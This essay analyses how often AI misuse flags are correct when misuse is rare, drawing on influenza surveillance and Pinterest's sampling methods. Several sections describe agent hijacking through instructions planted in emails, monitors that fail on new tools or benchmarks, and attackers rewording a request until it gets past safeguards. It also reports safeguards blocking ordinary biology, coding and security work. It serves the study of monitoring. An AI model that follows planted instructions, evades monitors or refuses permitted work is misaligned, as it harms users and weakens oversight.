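Anthropic has continued to use all three methods. In a threat report soon after the two papers appeared, it said that Clio, hierarchical summarization and classifiers had helped it find and ban accounts, including some that ran influence campaigns for several clients. By August 2025, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), it had extended summarization to harmful hacking. Investigators were also comparing signs of abuse, such as sudden spikes in an account's activity, with typical use.

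Since June 2026, Anthropic has generally required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, including for business customers whose data it previously did not keep. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same request, perhaps hundreds of times, until one version gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that analyzing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not sufficient against the most sophisticated misuse. It announces a system that will let customers store the data themselves and have their own staff review the flags. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can keep their data from being retained, so some traffic still cannot be analyzed over time. None of these announcements gives an error rate for Clio or for hierarchical summarization.

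The definitions the classifiers apply have also changed quickly. Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology questions blocked, because Anthropic wanted to release the model without waiting for a more precise classifier. When a classifier triggers, a less capable model answers instead. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt more harmless uses, retrained the classifier, and reported that these substitutions fell by about 85% for biology. If users asked the same questions before and after the change, at least that share of the earlier biology flags were on requests that the new rules allow.

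An analyst who saw only the number of flags might think that interest in dangerous biology had collapsed. Flag counts can mislead in cybersecurity too. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic expects about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool than under the earlier safeguards. Part of the drop comes from a decision to let users look for software vulnerabilities, so the drop does not measure how much better the classifier has become at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic adds that Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

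### Who gets flagged by mistake

A patient with RSV who meets the ILI definition does not have influenza but is still ill. CDC now labels the measure as respiratory illness, and the broader name makes the count more accurate because the patient belongs in it. A job seeker whose résumé triggers a classifier may have done nothing of concern, and no broader category of misuse would include asking for help with a résumé.

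Some false flags resemble the patient with another virus, because the conversation does contain dangerous material. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review of Anthropic contractors' conversations, in which a model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk for harmful biology. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from tests in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Many of the flags probably described the text correctly, since testers write dangerous requests on purpose. Testers are much rarer among ordinary users, so the same model would make a different mix of mistakes on public traffic.

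Being counted as an ILI case doesn't change how a clinic treats a patient, but a flag on an AI service can block an answer, lead an employee to read a private conversation, or contribute to the loss of an account. SC Media reported more than 30 complaints in April 2026 about Claude's coding tool flagging apparently harmless content, including Russian-language prompts and material for teaching security. The error rate can't be calculated from these complaints, because nobody knows how many affected users didn't complain.

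It is also hard to know how many bans are mistaken. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for violations of every kind, and received 398,000 appeals. It reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number appealed. The error rate among all bans could be lower, because users with a good case may be more likely to appeal. It could also be higher, if many wrongly banned users opened an account elsewhere instead of appealing.

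Mistaken flags on an AI service are also likely to fall on the same people repeatedly. A cold usually ends within a week or two, but a penetration tester or novelist may make similar requests every working day, so five flags in a week may reflect only a tester's normal work. Several flags on one account are therefore weaker evidence of misuse than they would be if each mistake were independent.

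## How many AI misuse flags are right when misuse is rare

A provider that knows which harmless users it tends to flag still needs to know what share of its flags are right. Published tests of detectors rarely answer this, because harmful cases are far more common in the test data than in real traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of systems that detect compromised or abnormal AI agents. In the test sets that mixed harmful and harmless cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. None of the evaluations varied that share to see what would happen if attacks were rarer.

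### Detectors of hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues ran such a test on detectors for hijacked AI agents. An AI agent acts through tools such as an email program or a payment service. An attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an incoming email, so that the agent sends the attacker money or data. The detectors score the record of each finished run, and flagged runs would go to an analyst.

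The main data came from AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial runs in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. The test pool had 831 hijacked runs, 600 ordinary runs and 225 hard negatives (harmless runs that resemble hijacked ones). The researchers set the threshold of each detector they trained so that it flagged 80% of the hijacked runs in the training data. They then measured each detector's error rates on the test runs and used Bayes' theorem to calculate what its positive predictive value (PPV, which AI researchers usually call precision) would be at lower attack rates.

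One detector combined the number of times an agent called each tool with ten features of its behavior, such as the length of the run. Its area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.879, meaning it would score a random hijacked run above a random harmless one 87.9% of the time. AUROC doesn't account for how rare hijacked runs are. If 2% of runs are hijacked, there are 49 harmless runs for each hijacked one, and on average about six of them score higher than it. If 0.1% are hijacked, there are 999, and about 121 score higher.

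In 1,000 runs with 20 hijacks, this detector would flag about 203 runs, of which only about 15 would be hijacks, a PPV of 7.6%. If 0.1% of runs were hijacked, the PPV would be 0.4%, or one correct flag in 250. In the test pool, where half the runs were hijacked, the PPV was about 80%.

The table compares it with other detectors. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. The researchers ran AlignmentCheck with two models and kept its rule for when to flag. The last column applies the published error rates to an attack rate of 0.1%.

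| Detector | AUROC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | PPV at 2% | PPV at 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Behavior only | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Behavior and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Behavior and order of tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 1.5% |
| Words in the full record | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% (at most 0.4%) | at least 77% | at least 15% |
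| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

The PPV depended as much on the type of harmless runs as on the attack rate. The detector based on behavior and tool counts flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs but 38.7% of hard negatives. At an attack rate of 2%, its PPV would be 11.7% if every harmless run were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were a hard negative. The published 7.6% assumes that 27% of harmless runs are hard negatives, a share taken from the benchmark rather than from real use. An AI provider would probably see a similar difference between a tool for security testers and a homework app, even if attackers were equally rare on both.

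### Why the best detector did not work elsewhere

The detector that read every word in the record made no false flags on the test runs. This was because each category of run in the benchmark came from its own template, which left traces in the wording. The token "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of ordinary training runs but in only 5% of hijacked ones. A detector could therefore separate the categories without learning anything about hijacking.

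Abbasi and colleagues confirmed this by applying the trained detectors to AgentDojo, a different benchmark with recorded runs of five commercial models. None of the detectors ranked hijacked runs above harmless ones better than chance, with AUROC values between 0.47 and 0.52. The word-based detector flagged nothing at the threshold from its training data. When the researchers trained it on AgentDojo instead, its AUROC was again nearly perfect, at 0.996, mostly because it recognized a few fixed phrases in the benchmark's attacks.

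AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.93 whether it used Llama 3.3 or Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its PPV still depended heavily on the model. At an attack rate of 2%, the PPV was 9.6% with Llama and 32% with Claude, although the second figure is uncertain (95% interval 20% to 59%). The Claude version flagged 3.8% of harmless runs on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift, so a provider that knew only the first figure would badly underestimate its false flags on traffic like AgentDrift's.

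New tools can cause the same problem. When the researchers hid all the tool names to simulate unfamiliar tools, the false-positive rate of the detector that read the order of tool calls rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. At an attack rate of 2%, its PPV would then be at most about 3%, even if it caught every hijack. Randomly hiding some tool names during training prevented most of this rise.

The user of a hijacked agent is a victim, so a monitor can look for actions the user never requested. In a misuse case, such as a user asking an agent to send scam emails, the agent does what the user requested and AlignmentCheck has no mismatch to find. The error rates in the table therefore cannot be used as estimates for a misuse detector. PPV depends on error rates and attack rate in the same way for both, and hard negatives are probably difficult for misuse detectors too, because a penetration tester's requests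 can be identical to an attacker's.

### A benchmark that includes deliberate misuse

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) covers misuse by the user as well as hijacking. The University of Oxford team assembled about 6,200 agent transcripts. In some of them, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent on their own. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email, sends it, collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and mails the stolen data to the attacker.

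The 17 monitor configurations tested differed in how much of the transcript they read, how often they gave a score, and whether they judged the conversation's content or the agent's actions. Monitors that judged actions reached an area under the curve of 0.95 for split-up requests and 0.99 for hijacks. Those that judged content did no better than chance on hijacks, at 0.52.

Many AI papers rank detectors by F1, a single score that combines PPV and sensitivity:

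F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity ÷ (PPV + sensitivity)

Pramod and colleagues reject F1 because it depends on the share of harmful transcripts, and they note that misuse is rarer in the world than in a benchmark built to study it. About half of their own transcripts are harmful. In the hijacking study, the detector based on behavior and tool counts would have an F1 of 0.79 with equal numbers of hijacked and harmless runs, but the same detector would have an F1 of 0.14 if 2% of runs were hijacked.

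They instead report sensitivity (recall) at a false-positive rate below 10%. Neither quantity depends on the base rate, so researchers can compare monitors fairly across test sets with different shares of harmful transcripts, as long as the harmless ones are similar. The limit represents the small fraction of harmless traffic that a company can practically stop or review.

A 10% limit on the false-positive rate is better suited to comparing monitors than to running one on a large service. On the hypothetical service with 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to misuse campaigns, a monitor with that rate would flag about a million innocent accounts. Even if it also caught all 100 campaign accounts, only about one flag in 10,000 would be right.

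The Oxford team also checked whether a monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. Every monitor did poorly on this measure when tested on split-up requests. Under the usual measures, a monitor gets full credit for flagging a harmful transcript too early, when an analyst would still find nothing wrong in it, so some of the correct flags in ordinary tests may be partly luck. Pramod and colleagues also expect their results to overstate real-world safety, since actual attackers can devise more inventive attacks than those in a benchmark.

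### How low the false-positive rate has to be

A provider can also start from the PPV it wants and work out the false-positive rate it needs. Half of all flags are right when true flags and false flags are equal in number:

base rate × sensitivity = (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the false-positive rate gives:

false-positive rate = sensitivity × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

With a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and a sensitivity of 90%, half of flags are right when the false-positive rate is 0.9 × 0.00001 ÷ 0.99999, or about 0.0009%, the same nine in a million as on the hypothetical service. For a different target PPV (the share of flags that are right), the provider multiplies this rate by (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. The table gives the highest false-positive rate that reaches each target at 90% sensitivity.

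| Base rate | For a PPV of 10% | For a PPV of 50% | For a PPV of 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 16.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% | 0.0009% | 0.0001% |

The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a false-positive rate of 19.2%, more than 20,000 times the rate needed for a PPV of 50% in the last row. The version of AlignmentCheck that did best on AgentDojo had a false-positive rate of 3.8%, still about 4,000 times the needed rate.

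A test on 100,000 innocent accounts is too small to confirm a false-positive rate of 0.0009%. If a detector makes no false flags on n harmless cases, its true false-positive rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. A provider would therefore need about 333,000 harmless cases without a false flag. The word-based detector made no false flags on 825 harmless runs, which is compatible with a true rate of 0.4%. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, its PPV could then be as low as 0.2%, even before allowing for its failure on other data.

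The provider would also have to be sure that the test cases were harmless. In a random sample of 333,000 accounts from the hypothetical service, about three would belong to campaigns. If the detector flagged three accounts in the sample, staff would have to investigate each one to learn whether the flag was correct.

### An upper limit on PPV from the share of traffic flagged

Outsiders seldom know a detector's false-positive rate, but companies sometimes publish how often their safeguards trigger. That figure is enough to put an upper limit on PPV. The number of true flags cannot exceed the number of true cases, so dividing both by the total number of flags gives:

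PPV ≤ base rate ÷ share flagged

If a detector flags 5% of traffic and 1% of traffic is misuse, at most one flag in five can be right, even if the detector catches all the misuse. The share of flags that are right (the PPV) is this limit multiplied by the sensitivity. In the hijacking study, dividing the 2% base rate by the 20.3% of runs flagged gives a limit of 9.8%, and multiplying that by the 77.1% sensitivity gives the published PPV of 7.6%.

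| Base rate | Limit if 5% is flagged | Limit if 1% is flagged | Limit if 0.1% is flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 40% | none | none |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |

"None" means that misuse is more common than flags, so the rule puts no limit on PPV.

Anthropic said its safeguards flagged fewer than 5% of Claude Fable 5 sessions on average. If the share was close to 5% and one session in 100,000 was part of a misuse campaign, at most one flag in 5,000 was right. For half the flags to be right at that flag rate, at least 2.5% of all sessions would have to be misuse of the kinds the safeguards cover.

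This estimate could be too low because "fewer than 5%" is only an upper limit. If the true share was 1%, the highest possible PPV would be five times higher. Anthropic published the figure on launch day and called it early data, so it may not describe later use by the public. The figure also counts sessions rather than accounts. If each campaign account on the hypothetical service ran 50 times as many sessions as an ordinary account, campaigns would make up about one session in 2,000, and the highest possible PPV would rise from 0.02% to 1%.

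Besides misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the safeguards also look for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic says people often do this on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. Distillation could therefore be much more common than attempts to build a weapon, and flags for it could be right much more often.

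Later updates made the safeguards trigger less often, and the same rule shows the most they could have raised PPV. If a company removes 60% of its flags without losing any true ones, PPV becomes 2.5 times as high. If it removes 85%, PPV becomes 6.7 times as high. Anthropic announced roughly these reductions for cybersecurity and biology in August and September 2026. A PPV of 0.02% would rise to 0.05% or 0.13%. Users would notice a large improvement, but nearly all the remaining flags would still fall on people who were not part of a campaign.

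Anthropic said the cybersecurity change meant 60% fewer false positives and, for users of its coding tool, about 60% fewer interventions of any kind. If both figures refer to the same traffic, either false positives made up nearly all the interventions or correct interventions fell by a similar proportion.

### How the flagged share varies with the work

The average is 5%, but the rate varies widely between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports how Fable 5 did on standard exams given by independent testers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the safeguards lowered the model's score from 93% to 56%. To cause that drop, they must have intervened on roughly 40% of the questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, the published pass rates imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks to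 a weaker model, if the overall rate is a simple average.

Because the questions on these tests came from evaluators rather than people planning an attack, the base rate of misuse and the PPV were both effectively zero. A biologist or chemist whose daily work resembles the test questions would presumably have seen far more interventions than the average user.

The share also depends on the classifier. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that safeguards triggered on 42% of FrontierBench, another benchmark, with the older classifiers and on 5% with Claude Opus 5's. A comparable OpenAI model's classifiers never triggered on it. Comparing flag counts between companies, or between two models from one company, would mostly measure these differences in classifier design.

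### When a flag on a harmless user is not a mistake

Anthropic intended many of these interventions, including the broad block on biology at Fable 5's launch. After the August update, it still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, including those from professional researchers. A flag on a vaccine researcher is therefore correct if the classifier is meant to find virology, but wrong if it is meant to find people who want to make a weapon.

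The same set of flags can have two very different PPVs, depending on what counts as a correct flag. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 requests, of which 600 concern a restricted topic and two come from people who intend harm. Its PPV is 60% for the topic and 0.2% for misuse. Anthropic counts errors in the first way in its documentation for Fable 5.1, where a false positive is a use that the classifier "is not intended to block". A company can reduce false positives in this sense by improving its classifier or by widening the list of uses it intends to block. An outsider can't tell from either kind of reduction what share of flagged users are malicious.

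Anthropic's published categories help distinguish classifier errors from intended behavior in individual complaints. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that Fable 5's safeguards rerouted routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic lists incident response and threat hunting as benign uses that the classifiers are not intended to block, so at least some of the rerouting Lee described appears to have been a mistake. If a penetration tester made the same complaint, the rerouting would have been intended.

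### Complaints about Claude Opus 4.7

Two months before Fable 5, Anthropic tested new cybersecurity safeguards on a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic said the safeguards would block requests that indicated "prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity uses", and that it would use the experience to prepare for releasing stronger models. The announcement did not include the safeguards' trigger rate, so readers cannot calculate the upper limit on PPV. The public evidence consists mainly of complaints.

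Those complaints described blocks well outside cybersecurity. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* mentions ordinary software development and computational work on the structure of biological molecules, as well as Russian-language prompts and security course material. Some users with an approved exemption for security work said the system did not recognize it when they used Anthropic's API. On the support forum of Cursor, a code editor that offers Claude, a user complained in the thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*. A reply blamed stricter filters than in the previous version and reported many false positives on legitimate code.

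These reports help identify which kinds of work were affected, but they give no error rate. SC Media's April count covers only one public site, and complaints there had been rising since October 2025, months before the model came out. Malicious users also have little reason to complain in public about a correct block, so a collection of complaints would be almost entirely about false flags even if most flags were right.

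Users can complain only about interventions they notice. Some of Fable 5's safeguards restricted help with developing advanced AI models, and at first these were invisible to users. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that hiding them had been the wrong tradeoff and that it would make them visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Complaints could have risen after the change even if the number of wrong flags had stayed the same.

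The commercial cost of the interventions is clearer than their error rate. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that the interventions were part of why his users wanted to rely less on Claude. If many security professionals leave, the flagged share will fall for a reason unrelated to misuse.

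### Common violations and rare campaigns

A broad flag can be informative about a common violation. Spam is a plausible example. Anthropic has banned millions of accounts for violations of all kinds, which suggests that some forms of abuse are far more common than one account in 100,000. Suppose 2% of the hypothetical service's 10 million accounts send spam, while 100 accounts take part in rarer campaigns such as espionage. A single rule flags 90% of each group and 1% of everyone else.

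| Group | Accounts | Flags |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spam | 200,000 | 180,000 |
| Rare campaigns | 100 | 90 |
| Innocent | 9,799,900 | 97,999 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 278,089 |

The company could truthfully report that 65% of its flags were right, but that figure would not show whether the rule could find espionage. Only about one flag in 3,100 would belong to a rare espionage campaign, so if the rule missed all 100 espionage accounts, the overall PPV would fall by only about 0.01 percentage points.

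Spam would also hide changes in the number of rare campaigns. A 1% increase in spam accounts would add 1,800 flags, twenty times as many as all the rare campaigns produce. The company would learn more by labeling each flag with the type of misuse it suggests and reporting a separate PPV for each type. Staff could estimate the PPV for spam by checking a few hundred flags. For espionage, they would need a much narrower rule, because a random sample of 300 flags from the current rule would usually contain no espionage accounts.

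## How flags are checked and the true rate of misuse is estimated

Health agencies also check a sample of their flags. Every week, laboratories test swabs from some patients with respiratory illness and report what share contain influenza virus. Multiplying that share by the share of visits that are for influenza-like illness (ILI) gives a rough estimate of how many visits are due to influenza:

combined index = share of visits for ILI × share of specimens positive for influenza

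Epidemiologists call this index ILI+. The table works it out for a winter week and a summer week, using figures from CDC.

| | Week ending December 27, 2025 | Week ending July 25, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visits for ILI | 8.2% | 0.9% |
| Specimens positive for influenza | 23,271 of 70,757 (32.9%) | 102 of 19,590 (0.5%) |
| Combined index | 2.7% | 0.005% |
| Influenza visits per 100,000 visits | about 2,700 | about 5 |

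The ILI share fell by a factor of nine between the two weeks, while the index fell by a factor of more than 500. In July, about 900 of every 100,000 visits were still for ILI, but nearly all of those patients had an illness other than flu. Late reports changed the winter index only slightly. In CDC's later data, 31.7% of 119,874 specimens were positive, which lowers the index to 2.6%.

### Which patients get tested

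Goldstein, Cobey and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting the Epidemic Sizes of Influenza A/H1N1, A/H3N2, and B*, used the index to compare influenza strains and listed the conditions under which it would track infections exactly. The share of ill people who see a doctor and the total number of visits would both have to stay constant. The reporting clinics would have to represent the population, and the tested specimens would have to represent the clinics' ILI patients. They acknowledged that none of these conditions fully holds, partly because doctors are more likely to test severe cases, but considered the index the best relative measure available from surveillance data.

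Hospital admissions with confirmed influenza fell by a factor of only 49, from 33,301 in the December week to 681 in the July week, according to CDC. Hospitals treat different patients and may test them differently, so neither ratio shows exactly how far infections fell.

The choice of specimens can badly distort the index. American public health laboratories mainly identify strains, so they often receive specimens that have already tested positive at another laboratory. In the December week, 994 of their 1,317 specimens (75%) contained influenza. Using that share would have raised the index from 2.7% to 6.2%. CDC therefore reports these laboratories separately and judges a season's intensity from clinical laboratories, which test mainly for diagnosis.

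Doctors in Spain's reporting network have less discretion over whom to test. They swab the first two ILI patients they see each week, according to *Transmissibility of influenza during the 21st-century epidemics, Spain*. Eales, McCaw and Shearer (2024), in *Biases in Routine Influenza Surveillance Indicators Used to Monitor Infection Incidence*, recommend adding a similar rule, such as testing every tenth ILI patient, to the tests that doctors order for treatment. They argue that a small random sample is more informative than a larger biased one. They also recommend that agencies publish ILI+ as their main measure, which few agencies do. In several American seasons between 2012 and 2020, the ILI share began to rise weeks or months before ILI+ did, so anyone relying on ILI alone would have misjudged when influenza arrived.

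### The same calculation for AI flags

An AI provider could estimate the share of accounts it correctly flags for misuse by multiplying the share it flags by the share of checked flags that reviewers confirm. Suppose it flags 2% of accounts in one week, and reviewers confirm 30 of 500 flags chosen at random, or 6%. The product is 0.12% of accounts. If it flags 3% of accounts the next week and reviewers confirm 20 of 500, or 4%, the product is still 0.12%, so the extra flags probably came from harmless use.

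*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) shows how much human review can change an estimate. The researchers used a language model to look for signs of vulnerability in 2,977 British police incident logs, and it classified 12.8% of them as containing evidence of substance misuse. People then reviewed some of the model's classifications, and adjusting for the errors they found lowered the estimate to 5.0% (95% interval 3.7% to 6.5%). The model had overestimated how common all four vulnerabilities studied were, mainly because many of its uncertain classifications were wrong.

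Multiplying the flag rate by the share of flags confirmed as misuse counts only the misuse that the rule flags. If the rule catches 60% of misuse, a product of 0.12% means a true rate of 0.2%. Similarly, ILI+ leaves out people with influenza who have no fever or never see a doctor. The Dutch estimates of how much ILI is influenza also cover only people who consulted a doctor.

### Correcting an observed rate for known errors

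An analyst who knows a rule's error rates can estimate the base rate without checking each week's flags. The share flagged is a mixture of true and false flags:

share flagged = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the base rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

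If a rule with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate flags 9.9% of accounts, the base rate is (9.9% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 10%. This result is exact if the error rates are exact, but in practice they are estimates. The table shows how the estimated base rate changes if the analyst's figure for the false-positive rate is off by 0.1 percentage points.

| True base rate | Estimate if analyst assumes 0.9% | Estimate if analyst assumes 1% (correct) | Estimate if analyst assumes 1.1% |
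|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 10.1% | 10% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.1% | −0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.11% | 0.001% | −0.11% |

The same small error hardly matters when one account in ten is a true case. When only one in 100,000 is, it produces either an estimate more than 100 times too high or a negative rate, which is impossible. This happens because the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so nearly all of the result is error in those numbers.

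More testing helps only up to a point. To measure a 1% false-positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, the provider needs about 38,000 accounts known to be innocent. If the base rate of misuse is 1 in 100,000, the provider would need about 1.5 billion such accounts to measure the false-positive rate to within half the base rate.

### How Pinterest measures rare violations

The image-sharing company Pinterest has estimated every day for more than a year what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Each day, a language model labels a sample of content according to a written policy (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

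Suppose that 0.1% of views go to violating content, and that the model catches 90% of these views and wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless views as violating. Out of a million views, it correctly labels 900 as violating and wrongly labels 999. About half the measured violations are then false, and the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true one. Missed violations affect the measured rate much less. If the model caught only half of the violations, the measured rate would be 0.15%, still above the true rate.

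For this reason, Pinterest tunes its instructions to the model mainly to avoid false positives, and checks many harmless items to measure how often the model wrongly flags them. It normally reports the uncorrected rate, but applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human reviewers' labels is large enough to look like a real change.

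A random sample of manageable size contains few violations, so Pinterest gives each item a weight, roughly its views multiplied by a risk score from an existing safety model, and samples items with higher weights more often. A small constant in the formula gives even low-scoring items some chance of being selected. The final estimate corrects for the resulting bias by counting each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Compared with sampling by views alone, the method found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels.

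Sampling can favor high scores too strongly. In a simulation with 300,000 items, moderate weighting raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by 46%. Very strong weighting raised the share to 20% but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with moderate weighting.

Suppose an AI provider reviews one in 100 high-scoring conversations and one in 10,000 of the rest. If reviewers find 12 cases of misuse in the first group and one in the second, the 12 represent an estimated 1,200 cases and the one represents 10,000. The estimated total is 11,200, but it would have been 1,200 if reviewers had not found that one case in the second group.

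Both the risk scores and the labels can drift as content and models change. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated risk scores less accurate, the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the interval around it widened by up to 63%. Drift in the labels is more dangerous because it shifts the estimate. On one policy, language models differed by 18 percentage points in the share of violations they caught, so replacing the model could look like a change in users' behavior.

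To detect such drift, people label a random part of each day's sample, and staff regularly retest the model on expert-labeled examples. If the measured rate jumps, the system relabels the same items, and experts examine those that most affected the result before anyone accepts the rise as real.

Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates confidential, so outsiders can assess its method better than its results. The system can typically detect a week-to-week change of about 5% to 7%, using 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day.

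### Searching what the rule did not flag

Reviewers cannot tell how much misuse the rule misses by checking only the cases it flags. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of how to detect expressions of grievance in text, uses three samples: sentences that score high on a word list, to measure how often the list is right; sentences that score low, to find what it misses; and a random sample of all sentences, the only one of the three that gives the base rate.

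*RealCompanion* (2026) applies the same principle to AI chat logs. Of 1,169 messages sampled without regard to content, 40 required memory of earlier conversation. The researchers searched 11,581 other messages for more examples and added 364. The additions made comparisons more reliable, but they were chosen because they required memory, so the researchers calculated rates from the first sample alone.

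On the hypothetical service with 10 million accounts, the rule flagged 90 of the 100 campaign accounts. Suppose staff investigate 10,000 of the 9.9 million unflagged accounts and find no campaign accounts. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with up to about 3,000 missed campaign accounts, so staff could not tell whether the rule's sensitivity was 90% or as low as 3%.

If one conversation in 100,000 belongs to a campaign, a random sample of 100,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000 conversations. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 10 million, because the sample must contain roughly 100 cases.

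American laboratories do a similar calculation when they look for new influenza viruses. *CDC's Influenza Virologic Surveillance Right Size Roadmap* (2022) says that officials began setting sample sizes statistically after the 2009 pandemic, rather than basing them on laboratory capacity. *APHL's Surveillance for seasonal influenza and novel influenza A viruses*, from the US association of public health laboratories, gives a goal for periods when influenza is widespread of detecting a new virus that makes up 1 in 700 influenza-positive specimens. A 95% chance of finding a virus that rare requires about 2,100 such specimens, less than 1% of the number of conversations needed to detect misuse at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

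If weighted sampling raised the share of campaign conversations tenfold, roughly as it did for two of Pinterest's policies, a sample of about 30,000 conversations would have a 95% chance of including one. Weighting helps only if campaign conversations get higher risk scores than others. A campaign of ordinary-looking office requests would get low scores, so weighting would make it harder to find than in a purely random sample.

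Language models make it affordable to label large random samples. Pinterest's system processes more than a million items a day. An AI provider could have a model label 300,000 random conversations with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and staff would then read about 300 harmless conversations and up to three real cases. This still involves looking through private conversations that gave no cause for suspicion. Pinterest uses the labels from its sample only for measurement, never to act against a user, and a similar rule would limit the harm of a wrong label.

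### What a reviewer can establish

Three real cases among 300 harmless ones are useful only if staff can recognize them. A laboratory test can detect influenza whatever the patient says about the illness, but someone reviewing a conversation has to infer intent from the text. The reviewer may be reading a criminal who claims to be a security tester, or a real tester who gives no explanation.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes cases that are hard to classify as either malicious or benign. An inexperienced user experimenting with a coding tool might accidentally produce a program that can spread between computers. Another user might openly intend harm and build working malware, with no sign that anyone deployed it. Anthropic's scoring system adds separate points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the impact, so a case still gets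 a score when one of these is absent or unclear. The score ranks cases by how concerning they are, but it does not establish that an account is malicious.

Reviewers also make mistakes when intent is not in question. In Pinterest's tests, a majority vote of three trained reviewers had a false-positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's on one policy, and 1.3 points lower on another. A single reviewer must therefore have wrongly labeled at least 1.9% of the harmless items in the first test as violations, although the test items may have been harder than average.

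When campaigns are rare, even smaller error rates than that would make most confirmed cases false. Suppose reviewers examine all 100,089 flags on the hypothetical service, recognize 90% of the campaign accounts and wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent ones. They would confirm 81 campaign accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only 7.5% of confirmed cases would be real. The combined index would overstate flagged misuse by a factor of 12.

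Several reviewers working independently would reduce careless errors, but a convincing lie could deceive all of them. Evidence from outside the conversation is more useful, such as a victim's report or proof of a tester's employment. Under Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, some business customers would review flags themselves, and they presumably know better what their staff are supposed to be doing. Cases with outside evidence could also serve as a test set for reviewers, though they would overrepresent campaigns careless enough to be caught.

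### What bans and appeals leave out

Enforcement figures are the main public evidence about misuse on AI services. Anthropic has published counts of banned accounts for each half-year since 2024.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
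| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

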